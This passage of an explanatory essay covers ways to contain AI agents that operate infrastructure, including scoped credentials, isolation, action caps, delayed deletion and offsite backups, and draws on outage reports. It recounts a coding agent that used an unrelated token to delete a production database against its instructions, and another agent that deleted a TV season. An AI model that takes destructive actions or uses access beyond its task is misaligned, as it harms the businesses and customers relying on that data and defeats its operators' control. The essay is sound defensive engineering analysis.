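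This matters for RAC, which first retries when an error looks temporary. It also matters for compensation, because refunding a payment that never arrived is a new mistake. Like the shop's payment script, the agent should check with the other system before it retries or compensates.

Suppose the shop's agent crashes after resending 150 of the 400 delayed payments, and its software restores it to the point before the first one, so it starts again. If the reviewed script builds each idempotency key from the order number, the payment company can recognise the 150 repeats, however the agent words its new request. But if the agent makes up the keys, those 150 customers may pay twice.

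When a repair fails, it is usually better to undo the changes but keep the agent's memory of the attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a rollback tool that returns them to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. STRATUS likewise passes notes from a failed attempt to the next one. Without those notes, the agent could repeat the same mistake after every rollback.

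### How many systems offer this

Few research systems have any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that 27 (6.2%) expose a rollback mechanism. That figure combines three kinds of rollback, and mechanisms for undoing effects on outside systems are even rarer. The share may be higher among agents that operate infrastructure, because the survey includes many papers about memory and retrieval, where there was little reason to build rollback.

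Newer designs are meant to leave less to undo. According to *Janus* (2026), a system called Atomix holds back irreversible actions, and another, Mnemosyne, sends outside requests only after committing the step that calls for them. Delaying an action suits an email or a refund that can wait, but it is less useful when an improvising agent needs the result to choose its next command.

An undo record also has to survive a crash, but this has had little testing. *Janus* reports that Atomix's crash tests stopped the software at chosen points within a single process, and that Mnemosyne's stress tests weren't crash tests. Neither set of tests shows what would happen if the machine holding the record failed halfway through a repair. On the night of the shop's outage, its storage quota is full, so the agent may not be able to save even the first entry unless it keeps its undo record somewhere else.

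## Limiting the damage from changes that cannot be tested or undone

Containment stays more effective than other safeguards when agents improvise, because it limits the harm a change can do even if nobody knows what the change is. A credential that works only in a test environment blocks an improvised deletion in production as reliably as a planned one, and a backup that the agent can't reach survives any command the agent runs. Review, rehearsal, canaries and undo all depend on knowing something about the change, such as its text or how to reverse it.

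People still have to set the limits in advance, so they need to know which parts of the system matter, but they don't need to predict what an agent will do to them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) designs limits for agents on Kubernetes, assuming that an attacker completely controls the agent. Limits that hold against an attacker should also hold when the agent is merely wrong. But the paper reports no measurements, so real incidents are the best available test.

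### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided on its own to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

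To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

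The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, after two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

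The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That guess may not be what led to the command, but the instructions didn't stop the agent from running it.

Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, adds that PocketOS had left a powerful key in its code and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the easiest way to create a token gave the token more access than the work required.

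### Credentials for one task

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *blast radius* as everything that one mistake can reach before a new authorisation is required. An agent's blast radius depends on every credential, network route and tool it can use, including those that nobody meant to give it. The PocketOS agent had a task in staging, but the token it used gave access to the whole account. As in the Kiro outage, the permissions were broader than the people involved had realised.

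Railway already offered narrower tokens, including one limited to a single environment of a project. A token for staging would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed to manage its production domains, it would have needed at least a production token, and The Daily WTF found that such a token can do anything in its environment, including deleting volumes. Only a token limited to changing domains would have been harmless if the agent used it, and Railway didn't offer one.

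*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each write permission cover one named capability on one target for a limited time. The shop could give its agent a credential that only lets it restart copies of the order service and expires after 30 minutes. If the agent decided to delete a volume, it would have to request a different credential.

This works only if the agent can't find a more powerful credential elsewhere. Podala Narasimha's design keeps credentials in separate tool servers, so the agent never sees them. Its network rules let the agent contact only the model provider and the gateway to those servers. Under such rules, the PocketOS agent couldn't have reached Railway's API, even with the token.

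An agent that found an old token and had open network access could bypass Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The PocketOS agent similarly didn't use the tools Railway had designed for agents. Abdelwahab, who recommends the MCP server, is therefore too optimistic in writing that an agent can't "go rogue" there.

Permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's account of a year of agent deployments, in which agents that could see too little made decisions from partial information. The shop's agent is more likely to leave the "unused" volume alone if it can see the accounting system's schedule. It makes sense to let the agent read widely, except for secrets and customers' private data, but to restrict what it can change.

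### Separate sections of the system

Isolation divides a system into sections so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others. *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, a personal view by AWS engineer Marc Brooker, illustrates the benefit with machines that are each down for one month a year, and so available about 92% of the time. If either of two such machines can do the work, the service is available 99.3% of the time when they fail independently, but only about 92% when they always fail together. Changes are a common cause of machines failing together, because one deployment can reach all of them, as can an agent whose credentials work in every section.

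An AWS outage in October 2025, which involved no AI agent, shows both the benefit of keeping regions independent and how easily a dependency between them can undermine it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a defect in its automation emptied the DNS record that programs use to find the address of the DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. Programs couldn't connect to the service there for nearly three hours. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. But Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, relied on an identity service in Northern Virginia, so its customers in every region temporarily couldn't use certain credentials to run queries.

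PocketOS had separate environments for staging and production, but the token worked in both. A separate Railway account for production, with no key to it on the developer's machine, would have kept the agent from reaching the database. Isolation protects less against faults within an isolated section, and it would not have helped if the agent had been working legitimately in production.

### Caps on one action

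A cap limits how much an agent may change at once. In Podala Narasimha's design, the Kubernetes API server lets agents change the number of copies of a service but not reduce it to zero. Because the server enforces this rule, it holds even if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass its usual tools.

AWS is adding a similar limit after the October outage. During the recovery, healthy machines failed health checks because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. Automation then took capacity out of service, which caused connection errors for customers left with too little. The new "velocity control" will limit how much capacity one load balancer, which distributes traffic, can remove when health checks fail. It should work whatever makes the checks wrong, so it would protect equally well against an agent acting on a mistaken diagnosis.

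A cap on the number of volumes wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted only one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that accounts for importance as well as number. Each resource *r* gets a score between 0 and 1 for the damage it could cause, and an agent may act on it only if

blast(*r*) ≤ *β*max − *β*consumed

where *β*max is the agent's total budget and *β*consumed is what has already been spent. If a production database scores 0.9 and the agent's budget is 0.3, the system refuses the deletion. But somebody has to assign the scores. A shop that has forgotten about its Sunday accounting job would probably give the accounts volume a score close to zero.

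Caps also fail when everything depends on one shared item. Services such as DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so a cap of 5% of records would have allowed the automation to empty the one that mattered. The shop's logging setting has the same problem because it is a single value, so the cap should count the copies that read it. The change would then affect 20 of 20 copies, which exceeds any sensible limit, and the agent would have to ask a person.

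### Time between actions

Brooker points out that spreading a change over time doesn't make a fault less likely, but it leaves fewer machines affected when somebody finds it. This only works if enough time passes between steps for problems to appear, and if somebody is watching for them and can fix them.

Suppose an agent may alter 5% of the order service's copies every ten minutes, starting at minute ten. With 20 copies, that means one per round. If the change is harmful and an engineer notices at minute 30, three copies, or 15%, have been altered. Without the limit, the agent could have altered all 20 in the first minute. In general, with a cap *c* and an interval *d*, the share altered by minute *t* is

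*c* × ⌊*t*/*d*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the share can't exceed 100%. If engineers usually take an hour to notice a fault, the same limit exposes 30% of the copies. A team should therefore base the interval on how long its past faults took to notice.

Waiting a fixed number of minutes is an imperfect check, because most faults appear when the system is doing work. If only three orders arrive in ten minutes at night, the shop learns very little from the wait. It could require both ten minutes and 500 orders before the next step.

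Waiting helps only if someone checks the results, and the engineer on duty may be asleep. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered it. This would catch an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in the service's database.

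Minimum intervals between actions protect against a harmful series of them, but they would not have protected PocketOS, where the first request did all the damage. Protecting against a single harmful action requires narrower permissions or a delay before the action takes effect.

### Twenty agents with the same mistake

Now suppose the shop has 20 agents, each limited to changing one copy of the order service every ten minutes. All of them read the same outdated instruction and conclude that the service needs a setting that will break it. If each agent chooses a different copy, all 20 copies will be broken within ten minutes, even though every agent stayed within its limit.

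If 20 agents each have an independent 1% chance of making this mistake on a given night, the chance that all 20 make it is practically zero. But if the mistake comes from an instruction they all read, that chance may be close to 1%. Copies of one model with the same instructions and documentation are much more like the second case.

Using different models helps less than one might expect because their errors tend to be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve this problem.

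Having the agents vote isn't a reliable solution either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These studies tested models on exam questions and forecasts, so they don't measure how often agents would make the same mistake in an outage. But the results make it unsafe to assume that the mistakes would be independent.

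The limit should therefore be set for the order service and shared by all 20 agents. Software outside the agents has to reserve a place in the current round before each action. If it only counted actions afterwards, two agents could both see one remaining place and use it. *Bounded Agents* requires the same kind of update before each action, and proves that an agent can't give a helper more scope or budget than it has itself. But the proof covers only a chain of agents delegating work to one another. Twenty agents that start separately would still have 20 budgets unless they shared one.

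### Deletion that waits

Delayed deletion takes a resource out of use at once but keeps its data for a set period. If it had applied to the API, it would have helped PocketOS more than any cap, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and could have cancelled the deletion.

Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how it works:

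1. Railway marks the volume with the time at which it will destroy the data, and emails the administrators.
2. A background process waits for 48 hours or until somebody cancels.
3. If somebody cancels, Railway removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody does, another process disconnects the volume from its services and destroys the data.

The API didn't have this protection. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer, antjanlaban, reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same `volumeDelete` request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the period to the API, announcing the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway now delays deletion of the backups as well.

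The delay has to apply to every deletion route. In the code that Abdelwahab published before the change, a volume was deleted immediately if the request didn't ask for a delay or lacked certain information. Delaying by default would be safer. The code also accepted a signal that ended the wait early, so an agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to send one.

During the wait, a deletion that would otherwise be permanent can be undone. Whether 48 hours is long enough depends on how soon someone misses the data. PocketOS's customers needed their reservations the next morning, within the 48 hours. But 48 hours would usually be too short for the shop's accounts volume, which only the Sunday job needs. The email might alert somebody in time if it goes to the accounting team as well as the engineers who think the volume is unused.

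### Data deleted inside the database

A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect the data from commands run inside the database. Soon after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after losing a company's bookings, customer details and financial records. The command had deleted a schema, which is a named group of tables, along with everything in it. It is unclear from the thread whether an AI agent was responsible, but any agent with enough database permissions could run the same command.

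The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of recovery. The accepted reply explained that the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume through Railway's API, whereas this customer's volume was intact and the command had run inside the database. The storage system treats deleting a schema as ordinary activity on a healthy disk, so the 48-hour wait doesn't begin. Railway couldn't reverse a single database command without a backup. The customer had copied the database's files and was trying to reconstruct the data from its log.

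A Railway customer's August 2026 post, *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*, describes another loss of data inside a database. A command had used the production database as a disposable "shadow" database, the same mistake the agent made in Antipov's account. The volume again still existed, but Railway's automated reply offered no way to restore the data.

Point-in-time recovery does cover such cases. Railway began offering it for the Postgres database on 15 May 2026, initially in early access (Railway, *Changelog #0290*, 2026). Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* explains that the database continuously copies its log of changes to separate storage, along with regular full backups. To restore the state just before a deletion, Railway creates a new database, loads an earlier backup and replays the log up to the chosen moment. The original database keeps running,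 so a team can copy back the lost tables without erasing newer orders.

Customers have to turn on point-in-time recovery before they need it, because it can't restore a database to any moment before the first backup. They should also give their agents database accounts that can't delete tables. An agent could still overwrite every row with a wrong value, so customers need the recovery log as well.

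### Backups the agent cannot reach

Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. The Daily WTF doubts that this was literally true, but where the backups were stored makes little difference to the customer if one request removes both. Railway's documentation had already warned that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says the request only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and mentions offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for all customers. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used to recover the data.

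Customers can't count on such a recovery. Less than two weeks earlier, Railway had told antjanlaban that a volume deleted in the same way was gone for good. PocketOS did get its data back, but only after working from old data for two days, and someone then had to reconcile the bookings made in that time with the recovered ones.

A backup protects against an agent only if the credentials that can delete the data can't also delete or overwrite the backup. Wiping a Railway volume still deletes its backups. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, only exports stored offsite survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide suggests putting exports either in a storage area in the same project or outside Railway. An agent with an account-wide token could probably delete exports in the same project, so storing them outside Railway is safer.

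Point-in-time recovery has a related weakness. The credential used to save the log can also change what is already saved, and an agent that can read the database service's settings may be able to obtain that credential. For a database on a single machine, switching off the feature also deletes the archive by default, once somebody deploys the change. An organization that lets an agent manage its database should therefore keep another copy in an account the agent has no key to, ideally in storage that blocks deletions for a fixed period.

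The copy also has to work. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the TV competition *The Challenge* shortly before broadcast. The season had to be edited again from the raw footage because the backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

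Railway's guide recommends restoring a backup into a temporary database, checking the row counts, and noting how long the restore took and how old the backup was. If PocketOS had done this before the incident, it would have discovered that its only independent copy was months out of date.

### What delay costs during an outage

Limits also slow down good repairs. If all 20 copies of the order service are failing and the agent has found the right repair, with a limit of one copy every ten minutes the last copy recovers after 200 minutes and the average copy after 105. The shop could shorten the wait by doubling the limit after each round, as long as the repaired copies stay healthy.

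| Minute | Copies altered, one per round | Copies altered, doubling each round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 7 |
| 40 | 4 | 15 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 |

Doubling finishes the repair two and a half hours earlier. But if the change is harmful and an engineer doesn't notice until minute 30, it will have reached seven copies instead of three.

AWS faced a similar trade-off in October 2025. The system that starts new virtual machines had so much delayed work that it couldn't make progress. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 the system was working again. The limits may have kept the system from stalling again, but they also caused many customers' requests for new machines to fail. AWS didn't fully remove the limits until 1:50 p.m., partly because another part of the system had its own backlog.

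The right limit depends on how much more damage a bad change could do during the outage. When all 20 copies are rejecting orders, a bad restart can't do much more harm, so an engineer could reasonably let the agent restart several at once. The agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limit, because it would base that decision on the same diagnosis that might be wrong. The limit on deletions should stay as it is, since the shop's data is still intact.

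With delayed deletion, the volume may also keep counting toward the storage quota until the wait ends. If it does, deleting it won't get orders moving again that night. The shop would do better to pay its cloud provider for a larger quota until the accounting team can say whether it needs the volume.
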